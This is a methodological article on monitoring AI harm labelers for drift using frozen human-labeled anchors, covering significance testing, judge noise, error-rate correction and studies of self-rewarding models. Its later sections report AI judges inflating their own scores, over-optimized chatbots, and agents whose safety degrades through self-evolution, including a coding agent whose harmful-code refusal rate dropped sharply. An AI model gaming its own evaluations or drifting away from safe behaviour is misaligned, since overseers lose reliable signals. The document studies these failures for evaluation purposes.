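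Deciding which differences to remove is harder. If the team treats every consistent difference as strictness, it will adjust away part of the Black raters' response to the lynching joke. Aroyo and colleagues reject that approach and treat differences between groups as diversity that a dataset should preserve. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the team checks where a difference occurs. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies a related model to hate-speech labels, adds a term for how much stricter a rater is on one question than on the others. It uses the term to compare language models with people, and the largest gaps suggested that the models took the questions about severe content more literally but applied the overall label "hate speech" more broadly. A similar term could show whether a group of people is strict about everything or only about certain harms. Correcting for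 general strictness is reasonable if all the raters are applying the same written policy, but a difference confined to one kind of harm may reflect knowledge that the other raters lack.

### Human raters drift too

A rater's severity can change during the job. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) lists rater drift among the well-documented effects in human essay scoring. Yet *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the usual statistical corrections treat a rater's severity and consistency as independent of the order in which the rater sees the items. The model that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used has no term for time either.

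The mix of items that raters see may be one cause of drift in their labels. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues reported that people widened a category as examples of it became rare. If raters of chatbot answers behave the same way, a long run of harmless answers would lead them to call milder ones harmful. The search-result experiment by Le and colleagues suggests the opposite danger, that people who get used to one answer will miss the exceptions. A team therefore can't safely assume which way its raters will move.

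Freezing labels protects them from later changes in how raters judge, but it preserves any drift that happened during labeling. Suppose a panel labels anchors about violence in the first week and anchors about medical advice in the sixth, and becomes more lenient in between. The frozen set will then hold medical advice to a looser standard than violence, and no one will be able to tell from the labels. Shuffling the anchors before labeling spreads such a shift across all the topics. Repeating some first-week items in the sixth week, without telling the raters, measures the shift directly.

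### What to store beside the label

All of these checks need more than a column of labels. To estimate severity or look for drift, the team needs each person's vote under a stable code name, with the date and time. DICES stores this for its smaller part, along with how long each rater spent on a conversation, which helped the DICES team find careless raters. It also stores each rater's gender, age group and ethnicity. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) uses DICES to show how a dataset's documentation can describe its annotators in a form that software can read.

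If a team settles disputes by discussion, it should keep the votes from before the discussion, because the consensus label doesn't show how close the case was. Recording a short reason for each vote helps distinguish disagreements about the harm from different readings of the reply. The team should also record the exact version of the standard, so that if the rules change, it knows which anchors people judged under the old ones.

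### One label or all the votes?

Suppose six of ten people call an answer harmful and the other four call it harmless. The labeler gives a 0.6 probability that the answer is harmful in one training round and 0.9 in the next. The team could have frozen either the majority label, "harmful", or the share of votes for it, 0.6.

| What the team froze | Measure | Labeler at 0.6 | Labeler at 0.9 | Apparent result |
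|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Agreement | Agrees | Agrees | No change |
| Majority label, counted as 1 | Squared error | 0.16 | 0.01 | Improvement |
| Share of votes, 0.6 | Squared error | 0.00 | 0.09 | Decline |

So the same movement can count as no change, as progress or as a loss of accuracy. Agreement with the majority can also misrepresent how large a movement is. A drop from 0.6 to 0.4 is smaller than the rise to 0.9, but only the drop changes the majority verdict and therefore affects agreement.

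The majority label is easiest to defend when the raters apply a written policy. The reply either breaks the policy or doesn't, and if it does, the four dissenters made a mistake and a labeler that becomes more confident has improved. A single label also suits the many developers whose labeler has to mark each answer one way or the other before training, and it makes agreement, kappa and the count of missed harms easy to calculate.

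When the question is how people perceive a reply, the vote share is the better target, since the labeler's 0.9 overstates how many of them object. If the developer samples training labels from the labeler's probabilities, replies like this one will enter the training data as harmful 90% of the time instead of 60%, and the next model will learn to treat disputed cases as settled. If the developer always takes the more likely label, the training data won't change yet, but the vote share still gives the team an early warning.

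The obvious objection is that ten votes measure public opinion badly. With a 6-to-4 split, a standard 95% interval for the share in the wider population runs from about 31% to 83%. If the true share is s, moving from 0.6 to 0.9 changes the squared error by

(0.9 − s)² − (0.6 − s)² = 0.45 − 0.6s,

which is a decline in accuracy if s is below 0.75 and an improvement if it is above. Ten votes can't rule out either for this one answer.

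The objection is much weaker for a whole anchor set. The change in error is linear in s, so random errors in the vote shares tend to cancel when the team averages over many anchors. Rounding each vote share to a majority label adds an error that doesn't cancel, because it always pushes the target toward 0 or 1. But more anchors won't help if the panel is unrepresentative, because every vote share will then be biased in the same direction.

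Most teams should freeze the individual votes, because they can calculate the majority from the votes but can't recover the votes from the majority. Before monitoring starts, they should decide whether a change in the votes or in the majority will count as evidence of drift, so that they can't later pick whichever makes the new labeler look better. If the labeler returns only a label and its answers vary from run to run, the team can estimate the probability by running it repeatedly on the same anchor. In this example, "harmful" would come up in about 60 of 100 runs in the first round and about 90 in the second.

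## How many anchors does it take to see a slow change?

Suppose an AI labeler agrees with the human labels on 450 of 500 anchors, or 90%. After the developer retrains it, 30 of its labels on the same anchors change from right to wrong and 12 change from wrong to right, so agreement falls to 432 anchors, or 86.4%. Whether the developer should attribute that drop to chance depends on whether they compare the two totals or the individual labels.

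### Count the labels that changed

McNemar's test is the standard test for a yes-or-no result measured twice on the same items. It leaves out the 458 anchors where nothing changed and looks only at the other 42. If retraining made the labeler neither better nor worse overall, each changed label was as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With b labels turning wrong and c turning right, the test statistic is

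(b − c)² / (b + c) = 18² / 42 ≈ 7.7.

Chance alone would produce a value that large about 6 times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.006).

If the team treats the two rounds as independent samples of 500, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its chance error) is about 2.0 percentage points. The 3.6-point drop is then only 1.8 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the team misses it. This standard error includes variation from one round having harder examples, which can't happen with a frozen set. Pairing the anchors across rounds removes that variation and lowers the standard error to about 1.3 points.

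*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a similar example using HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. Two models with scores near 50% must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing, or about 8 points with pairing.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with 15 to 100 items. For sets this small, he recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which counts the possible outcomes exactly. He warns against bootstrap intervals, which researchers get by resampling their data many times. On paired yes-or-no results, none of the bootstrap methods he tried reached its stated 95% coverage, even with 100 items. He instead recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which for the example above puts the true loss between 1.0 and 6.2 points.

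Running the test separately on the harmful and the harmless anchors is also worthwhile. In the earlier example with 400 anchors, missed harms rose from 10 to 20 while false flags fell from 30 to 20. If no other labels changed, the ten losses and ten gains cancel, and the test statistic for all 400 anchors is zero. For the 100 harmful anchors alone, it is 10²/10 = 10, with p about 0.002.

### How large a change can a set detect?

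Let n be the number of anchors and d the share whose labels flip between two rounds, in either direction. The standard error of the net change in agreement is about √(d/n). A change has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. But luck can also make a real change look smaller than it is, so for an 80% chance of detection (80% power), the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest net change that a team can expect to detect is therefore about

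2.8 × √(d/n).

With 8% of labels flipping, this gives:

| Anchors | Smallest detectable change in agreement | Same change in kappa, if half the anchors are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 points | 0.22 |
| 100 | 7.9 points | 0.16 |
| 200 | 5.6 points | 0.11 |
| 500 | 3.5 points | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 0.05 |
| 2,000 | 1.8 points | 0.04 |

Halving the detectable change takes four times as many anchors.

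The 8% is an assumption, but a plausible one when one model replaces another. Wang compared many pairs of language models on benchmarks and found that the quantity corresponding to d was usually close to A(1 − A), where A is a model's accuracy. At 90% accuracy that is 0.09. However, his models answered questions rather than labeling harm. A lightly retrained labeler may also flip far fewer labels than a replacement. If only 2% flip, 500 anchors can detect a change of 1.8 points.

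A team that wants results for each kind of harm needs many more anchors. Five hundred anchors spread over ten categories leave 50 in each, and the formula puts the smallest detectable change in one category at about 11 points. That figure is too low. If 8% of 50 labels flip, only four labels change, so the net change can't exceed 8 points. Even if all four are new errors, the mid-p value is 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. For an 80% chance of detection, the labeler would have to get about 13% of the category newly wrong while correcting none of its old mistakes.

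Testing ten categories at the 5% level also gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Dividing the 5% among the ten tests keeps that chance to at most 5%, but makes the smallest detectable change about 30% larger. A team that worries most about weapons and self-harm, for example, is better off putting several hundred anchors into those two categories than spreading them evenly across all ten.

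### A slow change needs a fixed starting point

Suppose the labeler loses half a percentage point of agreement every round. With 500 anchors and 8% of labels flipping between consecutive rounds, the standard error of the measured change is 1.3 points, more than twice the loss. The chance of a significant result is about 7% per round, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. A team that compares each labeler only with its predecessor could approve many in a row, each slightly worse than the last.

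A slow loss is easier to detect if the team compares each labeler with the round-zero labeler, the one in use when monitoring began. The losses add up over the rounds, while the standard error grows much more slowly. After ten rounds the labeler has lost 5 points. More labels will differ from the originals by then, say 12%, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points and a 90% chance of detecting the loss.

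Under these assumptions, the chance of finding the change still doesn't reach 80% until about the ninth round, after the developer has trained on eight rounds of increasingly faulty labels. With 2,000 anchors, it would reach 80% in about the fifth. Testing every round against round zero also makes a false alarm more likely, so a team that does this should use a test that stays valid however often the team checks it.

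The comparison also depends on a good record of round zero. If the team ran the first labeler only once, random error in that run affects every later comparison. An outside provider may withdraw a model, so the team should run the original labeler on the anchors several times while it is still available.

### The same labeler can give two answers

A language model used as a labeler can give different verdicts on the same item even when the model hasn't changed. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two such models contradicted themselves on repeated trials. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o-mini did so 13.3% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 13.9%. At zero, which should remove the deliberate randomness, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. The paper suggests that the remaining contradictions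 come from the provider's computers, for instance from rounding differences when they process requests in batches. The test used only 29 questions, so the rates are rough.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found a similar problem in four newer judges, each run at a fixed version and temperature zero. The share of verdicts that changed between identical runs ranged from 0.13% for one judge to 5–10% for another, and was about 40% on close calls. A team therefore has to measure its own labeler's noise rate instead of using one from another labeler. An anchor set with many borderline cases will also show more noise than one with mostly clear cases.

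These random flips mostly cancel in the total. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning an unchanged judge altered 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts but moved the overall score by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. The 21.2% rate was probably high because the judge was choosing between two closely matched models, and the paper warns that the rate would need to be measured separately for a judge that classifies answers. But individual anchors can still flip by chance with that kind of judge. If a team looks for a pattern in the 30 anchors that newly went wrong, some of them may have flipped by chance, and the team can't tell which without another run.

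Random flips don't bias McNemar's test, because an unchanged labeler is as likely to gain a correct label as to lose one. But they raise d, which makes a real change harder to detect. The test can still give false alarms if something affects a whole run, such as a change in the provider's hardware that makes every verdict slightly stricter. Repeating the run on another day helps catch this.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) applied this kind of noise check to safety judges in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* They tested whether judges of AI agents changed their verdicts when someone reworded the safety policy without changing its meaning. They ran the original prompt three times at temperature zero, measured how often pairs of runs disagreed, and subtracted that rate from the flip rate after rewording. Up to 9.1% of verdicts flipped beyond the noise, but a larger and more capable judge,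 GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess flips. The same subtraction works for two training rounds. If 8% of anchors flip after retraining and 5% flip between identical runs, retraining accounts for roughly 3 percentage points.

How much the noise matters depends on what the team wants to claim. One claim is that the labeler changed on these 500 anchors. If the labeler always gave the same label to the same answer, a single flipped anchor would prove that it had changed. If 5% of labels flip at random, we should expect about 25 flips and a typical net change of about √25 = 5 anchors. The net loss of 18 anchors in the opening example is 3.6 times that, so random variation is an unlikely explanation.

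To claim more broadly that the labeler has become worse at judging answers in general, the team also has to allow for its choice of anchors, because another 500 might have included fewer of the cases that retraining affected. McNemar's test covers this uncertainty, and by that measure the same loss is only 2.8 standard errors. Wang illustrates the difference with two models that never change their answers. If one gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other gets 52, the second is certainly better on those questions, but it may well not be better on the next hundred. The broader claim also requires the team to have drawn the anchors at random from the answers the claim covers.

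Repeated runs can make up for a shortage of anchors. Suppose the team runs each labeler five times on every anchor and averages the results. The 5% due to noise shrinks to 1%, the 3% due to retraining stays, and d effectively falls from 8% to 4%. With 500 anchors, the smallest detectable change drops from 3.5 points to 2.5, the same gain as doubling the set, with no extra human labeling. The benefit can be larger when noise dominates, as in the HumanEval example, where averaging reduced the detectable difference between two models from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. Averaging can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of anchors.

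### Are 30 to 50 anchors enough?

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for researchers who use language models to label business documents, suggests a much smaller set. Researchers who follow it keep an "audit set", which resembles an anchor set except that human labels are optional. They rerun it whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or settings change, and they store a digital fingerprint of the frozen file to detect tampering. About 60% of the items should be typical cases, 30% should lie near the boundary between labels, and 10% should test unusual readings of the rules.

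Under the protocol's cut-offs, a change in kappa of less than 0.05 passes, a change between 0.05 and 0.10 calls for investigation, and anything larger stops the work. For yes-or-no labels, Camuffo and colleagues write that 30 to 50 items are enough to detect a change above 0.05 "with reasonable confidence", though they recommend 100 items for most uses.

The arithmetic doesn't support the lower figure. If half the anchors are harmful, a change of 0.05 in kappa corresponds to 2.5 percentage points of agreement, or 1.25 labels on a set of 50. McNemar's test has about a 10% chance of detecting a true loss of this size if 8% of labels flip. On 30 anchors, a single changed label moves kappa by 0.067, which is enough to trigger an investigation.

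False alarms would also be common. Suppose a team reruns an unchanged labeler on 50 anchors and 8% of the labels flip at random. The change in kappa would be large enough to call for an investigation about 44% of the time, and large enough to stop the work about 20% of the time.

The protocol has researchers take repeated samples and use the majority verdict, which would remove many random flips. But even with no noise and every changed label a new error, it takes about 270 anchors to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.05 change in kappa. At a flip rate of 8%, it takes about 1,000. If only a quarter of the anchors are harmful, it takes about 1,800, because each point of agreement then changes kappa more. Weng and colleagues, who planned their sample sizes in advance, used 300 items to look for a 5-point excess in flips, an effect twice as large.

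The freezing rules and the list of events that call for a rerun are sound for a set of any size. A hundred anchors can catch a collapse, such as a new model that reverses the labels. For slow drift, a fixed cut-off of 0.05 is misleading on a small set, and the team should report an interval around the change so that readers can see how large a loss the anchors can't rule out.

### From anchor errors to the harm rate in a batch

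Besides showing whether the labeler changed, the anchors can help estimate what share of a large AI-labeled batch is harmful. Suppose the labeler flags 12% of 100,000 answers. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the labeler misses some harmful answers and flags some harmless ones.

The correction uses two figures from the anchors. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the labeler flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. If θ is the true harm rate, the share flagged is

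flagged = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate is 0.07/0.80 = 8.75%. The labeler catches about 7,440 of the 8,750 harmful answers in the batch. It also wrongly flags about 4,560 of the 91,250 harmless answers, so more than a third of its 12,000 flags are false.

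Suppose the next labeler also flags 12% of its batch, but its specificity on the anchors has fallen to 0.93. The estimated amount of harm drops by more than a quarter, to 0.05/0.78 = 6.4%. A team that watched only the share of flags, or kept using the old error rates, would see no change.

These estimates are less precise than they look because the error rates come from a limited number of anchors. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for this. With 100 harmful and 300 harmless anchors, their formula puts the first batch's harm rate between about 5.4% and 11.5%, however many answers the batch contains. The gap between 8.75% and 6.4% could therefore be due to chance, though the paired test on the harmless anchors is a better way to check whether specificity fell.

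Uncertainty about specificity accounts for more than nine-tenths of the variance in this example, because most answers are harmless and a small error rate among them produces many false flags. Lee and colleagues derive the best split for estimating the harm rate, which here is about four harmless anchors for each harmful one. A team that mainly fears missed harms needs a larger share of harmful anchors, since only those can reveal misses.

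In simulations with 1,000 AI-labeled items and 200 human-labeled ones, the corrected 95% interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while an interval around the raw AI score almost never did. Lee and colleagues also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. The correction reduced the bias for all six models they examined. But for all seven judges whose error rates they measured, a direct estimate from the same number of human labels would have been less variable.

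### When the anchors have to resemble the batch

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels differently. The team takes a random sample of the batch, has people label it, and calculates how far the AI labels are off on average. It then subtracts that gap from the AI's figure for the whole batch:

estimate = share flagged in the batch − average of (AI label − human label) in the sample,

where a harmful label counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased at any sample size if the sample and the batch come from the same source. A refinement, PPI++, gives the AI labels more or less weight according to how closely they follow the human ones.

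For the batch with a true harm rate of 8.75%, the methods compare as follows.

| Use of 400 human labels | 95% margin | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the rate from the human labels alone | ±2.8 points | The labeled answers are a random sample of this batch |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.4 points | The same |
| PPI++ | ±2.0 points | The same |
| Correct with error rates from 400 frozen anchors | ±3.0 points | The labeler's error rates are the same on the anchors and in this batch |

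The frozen anchors give the widest margin, but the team can reuse them for the next batch without new human labels. They are a random sample of only the first batch, even when the team uses them to check the tenth.

Prediction-powered inference can fail completely when the anchors have the wrong mix of harmful and harmless answers. In a set with 100 harmful and 300 harmless anchors, a labeler with the error rates above misses 15 harms and raises 15 false flags. The errors cancel, so the average gap is zero and the method leaves the estimate at 12% instead of correcting it to 8.75%. The Rogan–Gladen formula handles this case correctly because it treats the two error rates separately. Lee and colleagues consider this its main advantage, since people usually choose calibration examples to study a judge's errors and then keep them while the incoming data change. A team that deliberately adds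 harmful or borderline anchors can correct the mix for the batch they came from by recording how likely each answer was to be selected and weighting it accordingly.

Anchors with the correct mix of harmful and harmless answers can still produce a wrong estimate if the answers themselves differ from those in the batch. Suppose the harms in the batch are subtler than those among the anchors, and the labeler catches 70% of them instead of 85%. The true rate is then 0.07/0.65 = 10.8%, but the team will still report 8.75%.

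*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that borrowed error rates can be badly misleading. In the study, AI judges marked two models' answers to exam questions. The sum of sensitivity and specificity, minus 1, measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones, with 0 for a judge that can't and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on the answers of Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 on those of Gemma 3. The correction divides by this number, so when it is small, slight errors in the borrowed rates cause large errors in the result. In the biology comparison, using one set of error rates for both models reversed the result, and the confidence interval excluded the true value.

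The labeler in the running example scores 0.80, so it is much safer to correct. But the training loop creates the situation Fiedler warns about, because each round's chatbot writes new answers while the anchors still contain answers from an older one. He recommends measuring the judge separately on each model's answers before sharing error rates between models. For a safety team, that means having people label some of the new chatbot's answers.

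A judge that agrees well with people still needs the correction. Arawjo simulated studies in which researchers validated a judge against human labels and then ran significance tests on its raw scores. On five-point ratings, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several standard measures, a range that many researchers would call almost perfect. For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. A judge can agree with people on nearly every answer and still make its few mistakes mostly on one side of a comparison. With a batch of 100,000 answers, even a small bias of that kind will look highly significant.

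## What have frozen human labels shown when models train on AI judgments?

A direct test would train several generations of models on AI-made harm labels and have each generation label the same human-labeled answers. A limited literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that did this for harmlessness or ethics, though one may exist. Some studies have tested AI harm labelers against fixed human labels, but not over successive training rounds. Others have followed labelers through several rounds, but for judging the general quality of answers rather than harm. The main experiments on whether flaws grow over rounds used AI scores instead of fixed human labels.

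### A single test before training

Before Anthropic's researchers trained on a model's harmlessness labels in *Constitutional AI*, they tested whether language models could pick the better of two answers. They used 438 comparisons that they had ranked themselves for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Of these, 221 came from an earlier project and had become too easy, with models picking the right answer well over 90% of the time. The researchers therefore wrote 217 harder ones, mainly about subtle harms. In some of these, a harmless and helpful answer ranks above an evasive one.

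The team compared two kinds of judge, at sizes up to 52 billion parameters. Preference models were trained on several hundred thousand human preference labels, while ordinary language models received each comparison as a multiple-choice question. The language models improved with size, and the larger ones improved further when they reasoned step by step before choosing. From these trends, the researchers expected language models above 52 billion parameters to compete with the preference models.

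Two smaller sets dealt only with harm. In one, models judged whether the assistant had behaved harmfully in 254 conversations. In the other, they sorted 287 examples into nine types of harm. The 254 conversations were all clear cases, because the team kept only those that both the crowd worker and a second reviewer had rated at an extreme of the harmfulness scale. Like gold questions chosen for clarity, they couldn't reveal a change in how borderline harms were judged.

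The researchers could have used any of these sets as an anchor set, but they used them to compare models of different sizes rather than successive labelers. They then generated 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in a single round of labeling, so there was no later labeler to check.

Even in that single round, training the chatbot for too long made it overly harsh or led it to add stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers. The researchers attribute this to over-optimization, in which the chatbot learns to score well in ways that people wouldn't endorse. Rerunning the labeler on the 438 comparisons would not have revealed the problem, because the labeler hadn't changed.

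The paper proposed updating the preference model with new AI feedback as the chatbot's answers changed, and noted that this process could be fully automatic. Later researchers built such loops, though mostly to make answers more useful.

### A test set that grew with each batch

For its chatbot Llama 2-Chat, Meta instead had people compare pairs of answers from the latest version of the chatbot. The team used their choices to train better reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the team held out 1,000 examples from each batch of human labels and pooled the safety examples into a test set called Meta Safety.

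The final safety reward model picked the answer that people preferred in 64.5% of the Meta Safety pairs. GPT-4, which was not trained on Meta's labels, did so in 58.1%. These figures are low mostly because of close comparisons. The safety model matched the annotators' choice 94.3% of the time when they had rated one answer significantly better, but only 55.3% of the time when they had rated the difference negligible or were unsure.

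Each 1,000-example slice can stay frozen, but the pool changes whenever a new slice is added. If a tenth of the pairs shifted from the clearest category to the closest one, an unchanged reward model would lose 3.9 points of accuracy. A team that wants to detect labeler drift should therefore report results on the first slice separately. The newer slices can still show how the labeler handles the current chatbot's answers.

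The team also used Meta Safety to test the filter that determined when the safety score took priority in training. At the chosen cut-off, 89% of the answers the filter flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe answers.

*Llama 2* is a precedent for holding out human safety labels over successive batches, but its reward model learned from human judgments, so the paper doesn't show what happens when AI labels replace human ones.

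### Models that judge their own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model both write answers and judge them. They first trained Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and examples of good judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model score answers that people had already ranked, and kept only the judgments whose order matched the human ranking.

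For self-training, the model then wrote four answers to each new request and scored each answer out of 5 three times. The researchers averaged the scores and paired the highest-scoring answer to each request with the lowest-scoring one. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The resulting model wrote and judged the next batch of answers. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

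The team kept 541 instructions out of training, each with an average of 2.85 answers that people had ranked. After every round, it measured how often the model ranked two answers to the same instruction in the same order as people had. This is effectively an anchor set, although its labels concern quality rather than harm. The judging prompt tells the model to award points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.

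Later that year, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a third role, in which the model compared pairs of its own judgments and trained on the ones it preferred, in the hope of becoming a better judge. The experiment trained the much smaller Llama 3 8B for four rounds, with this judge training in only the first two. The held-out set had 190 prompts with 580 human-ranked answers. For comparison, the researchers also ran four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding.

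| | Self-rewarding, Llama 2 70B | Self-rewarding, Llama 3 8B | Meta-rewarding, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | 541 | 190 | 190 |
| Before self-training | 78.7% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| After round 1 | 80.4% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| After round 2 | 81.7% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| After round 3 | not run | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| After round 4 | not run | 61.5% | 63.0% |

The figures for the two base models aren't directly comparable, because the test sets differ and the papers may treat ties differently. (Yuan and colleagues also number their rounds from the initial training on human data, so their "iteration 2" is the first self-training round here.)

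The larger model appears to have become a slightly better judge, but its 3-point gain is hard to distinguish from chance. The 541 instructions yield at least 1,400 pairs of answers, but pairs from the same instruction aren't independent. If about 16% of verdicts flipped between models, consistent with Wang's finding that the flip rate is often close to A(1 − A), the gain would be between 1.7 and 2.8 standard errors. The gain from either round alone would not be convincing.

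Some of the gain may also have come from fewer ties. Before self-training, pairwise accuracy was 65.1% with the judging prompt the team adopted and 26.6% with another it tried. A result so far below 50% suggests that tied scores counted as errors. If so, a labeler could raise its accuracy just by giving equal scores less often.

For meta-rewarding, agreement dropped by 5.5 points in the first round and rose by 8.9 in the second. By the fourth round, it had fallen 3.7 points, almost exactly to where it started. By a similar calculation, the second-round rise was 2.5 to 4.5 standard errors, so it was probably real. The later fall was only one or two standard errors and could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that the gains faded because the model's own answers had become less like the human-written ones in the test set.

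The second-round model had the highest agreement with people, even though it was trained on labels from the first-round model, which had the lowest. If the measurements are right, a labeler's errors don't simply carry over to the next model and accumulate. But this was one run, and the second-round model also received judge training.

### Rising scores that people did not confirm

As judged by GPT-4, the meta-rewarded model's answers improved every round. The model's length-adjusted win rate against a reference model rose from 25.5% before self-training to 39.4% after four rounds, but its agreement with the human rankings fell during the last two. A model can write better answers without becoming a better judge, so a team that tracked only the win rate would have missed this decline.

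The study also used GPT-4 to check the judge in two ways. First, GPT-4 and each round's judge labeled the same 170 pairs of answers from the original model. Their agreement stayed nearly flat over the four rounds, at 56.5%, 55.1%, 58.6% and 57.4%.

For the second check, each round's judge scored seven answers to a prompt, and GPT-4 then decided whether the highest- or lowest-scoring answer was better. The judges' agreement with GPT-4 rose steadily across rounds, from 60.1% to 64.5%. This may not mean that they got better at judging, because each judge chose its own test pairs. A judge that learns to pick pairs with a more obvious difference will agree with GPT-4 more often, even if it gets no better at hard cases.

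GPT-4's verdicts on the 170 pairs were at least fixed, but neither check used human labels, so neither shows whether people would approve of a change in the judge.

The judge's average score also rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds, a change that the human rankings were poorly suited to detect. One likely cause was that when the model compared its own judgments, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second.

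If every score rises by the same amount, the order of the answers doesn't change, so their agreement with a ranking doesn't either. This does little harm while the developer trains on comparisons. But if a safety team uses a cut-off to turn the scores into labels, some answers that used to fail will pass. A developer who trains on harmful-or-harmless labels therefore needs anchors labeled the same way, not just rankings.

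Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary and left safety evaluation for future work. They hoped a better judge would catch safety problems that earlier rounds missed. Later work has extended self-judging to other tasks. For example, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual reasoning steps, because earlier versions did poorly at mathematics.

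*SIGMA* (2026) applies the idea to safety. A model writes its own training data and a scoring guide for each task, then judges its own answers. The only human input is a written specification of how the model should behave. A frozen set of human harm labels would be especially valuable here because people don't label any of the training examples.

### Do errors grow from round to round?

Self-training could affect a labeler's bias in several ways. Let e_t be the labeler's bias after t rounds, for instance the number of percentage points by which it has become too lenient. In a simple model,

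e_(t+1) = g × e_t + b,

where g is the share of the old bias that passes to the next labeler and b is the new bias that each round adds. If g is below 1, the bias levels off. If g is exactly 1, it grows by the same amount every round, and if g is above 1, it grows faster and faster. With no bias at the start and half a point of new bias per round, the results are as follows.

| Share passed on (g) | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
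|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 points | 2.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 1.0 | 1.5 points | 5.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 1.1 | 1.7 points | 8.0 points | 28.6 points |

After three rounds, the three cases differ by at most half a point, which is far too little to detect with a set of 190 or 541 prompts. The self-rewarding experiments, which ran for two and four rounds, show no collapse in judging ability, but they are not enough to determine whether a bias will level off or keep growing.

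In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran many more rounds, but they studied the traits of models that write answers, not the accuracy of labelers. They gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or a cynical view of humanity, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100, with no human labels as a reference.

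When the researchers trained on chat answers or free-form documents, they generally restarted each round from the original model, so a trait could pass from one round to the next only through the data. The trait usually persisted or faded, and in the document experiments it grew in 12 of 270 trials. In the chat experiments, growth was sensitive to small changes in the starting data. One model became much more superstitious when the researchers started with 24 examples of the trait, but with 26 the trait nearly vanished by the sixth round. With enough data, a trait could last for at least 20 rounds without growing.

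Traits did grow reliably in one setting. The team used DPO with the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's answers as rejected, and trained the same model further in every round. In some runs, the trait reached an extreme level. When the team restarted from the original model each round, the growth mostly disappeared.

The self-rewarding experiments also kept training the same model, which was one of the conditions under which traits grew. But the model in the self-rewarding experiments chose among its own new answers and could select those with less of a trait. The DPO experiment by Roe and colleagues was designed to treat the latest model's answers as the preferred ones. A safety team might still reduce its risk by restarting each labeler from the same original model, although the labels can carry an existing bias forward even then.

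The finding that traits rarely grow also depends on how growth is defined. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as growing only if it rose at least 15 points above its level in the first model with the trait, in the fourth round or later. This sensibly avoids counting noise, but a safety team would worry about much smaller changes in the share of harms its labeler misses.

### When training on other tasks weakens safety

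*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict this reassuring result. The team trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps on coding problems that the models invented and solved themselves, and tested their answers to harmful requests every 10 steps. The share of safe answers trended downward. Other models that had trained on tasks they created themselves also became less safe.

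Nobody labeled harm during this training, so the decline couldn't have come from faulty harm labels. The test's own AI classifier decided which answers were safe. Because the classifier stayed the same, the trend suggests that the answers really changed. However, the study didn't follow a labeler or compare one with fixed human labels over the 200 steps.

Safety also fell in an experiment that changed no model weights. A coding agent worked on software problems for three rounds and stored lessons from them. With those lessons in its prompt, its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In a separate test of 40 hand-written cases, Shao and colleagues had both a person and an AI judge assess the agents' responses. The person judged new responses, so those judgments weren't frozen labels.

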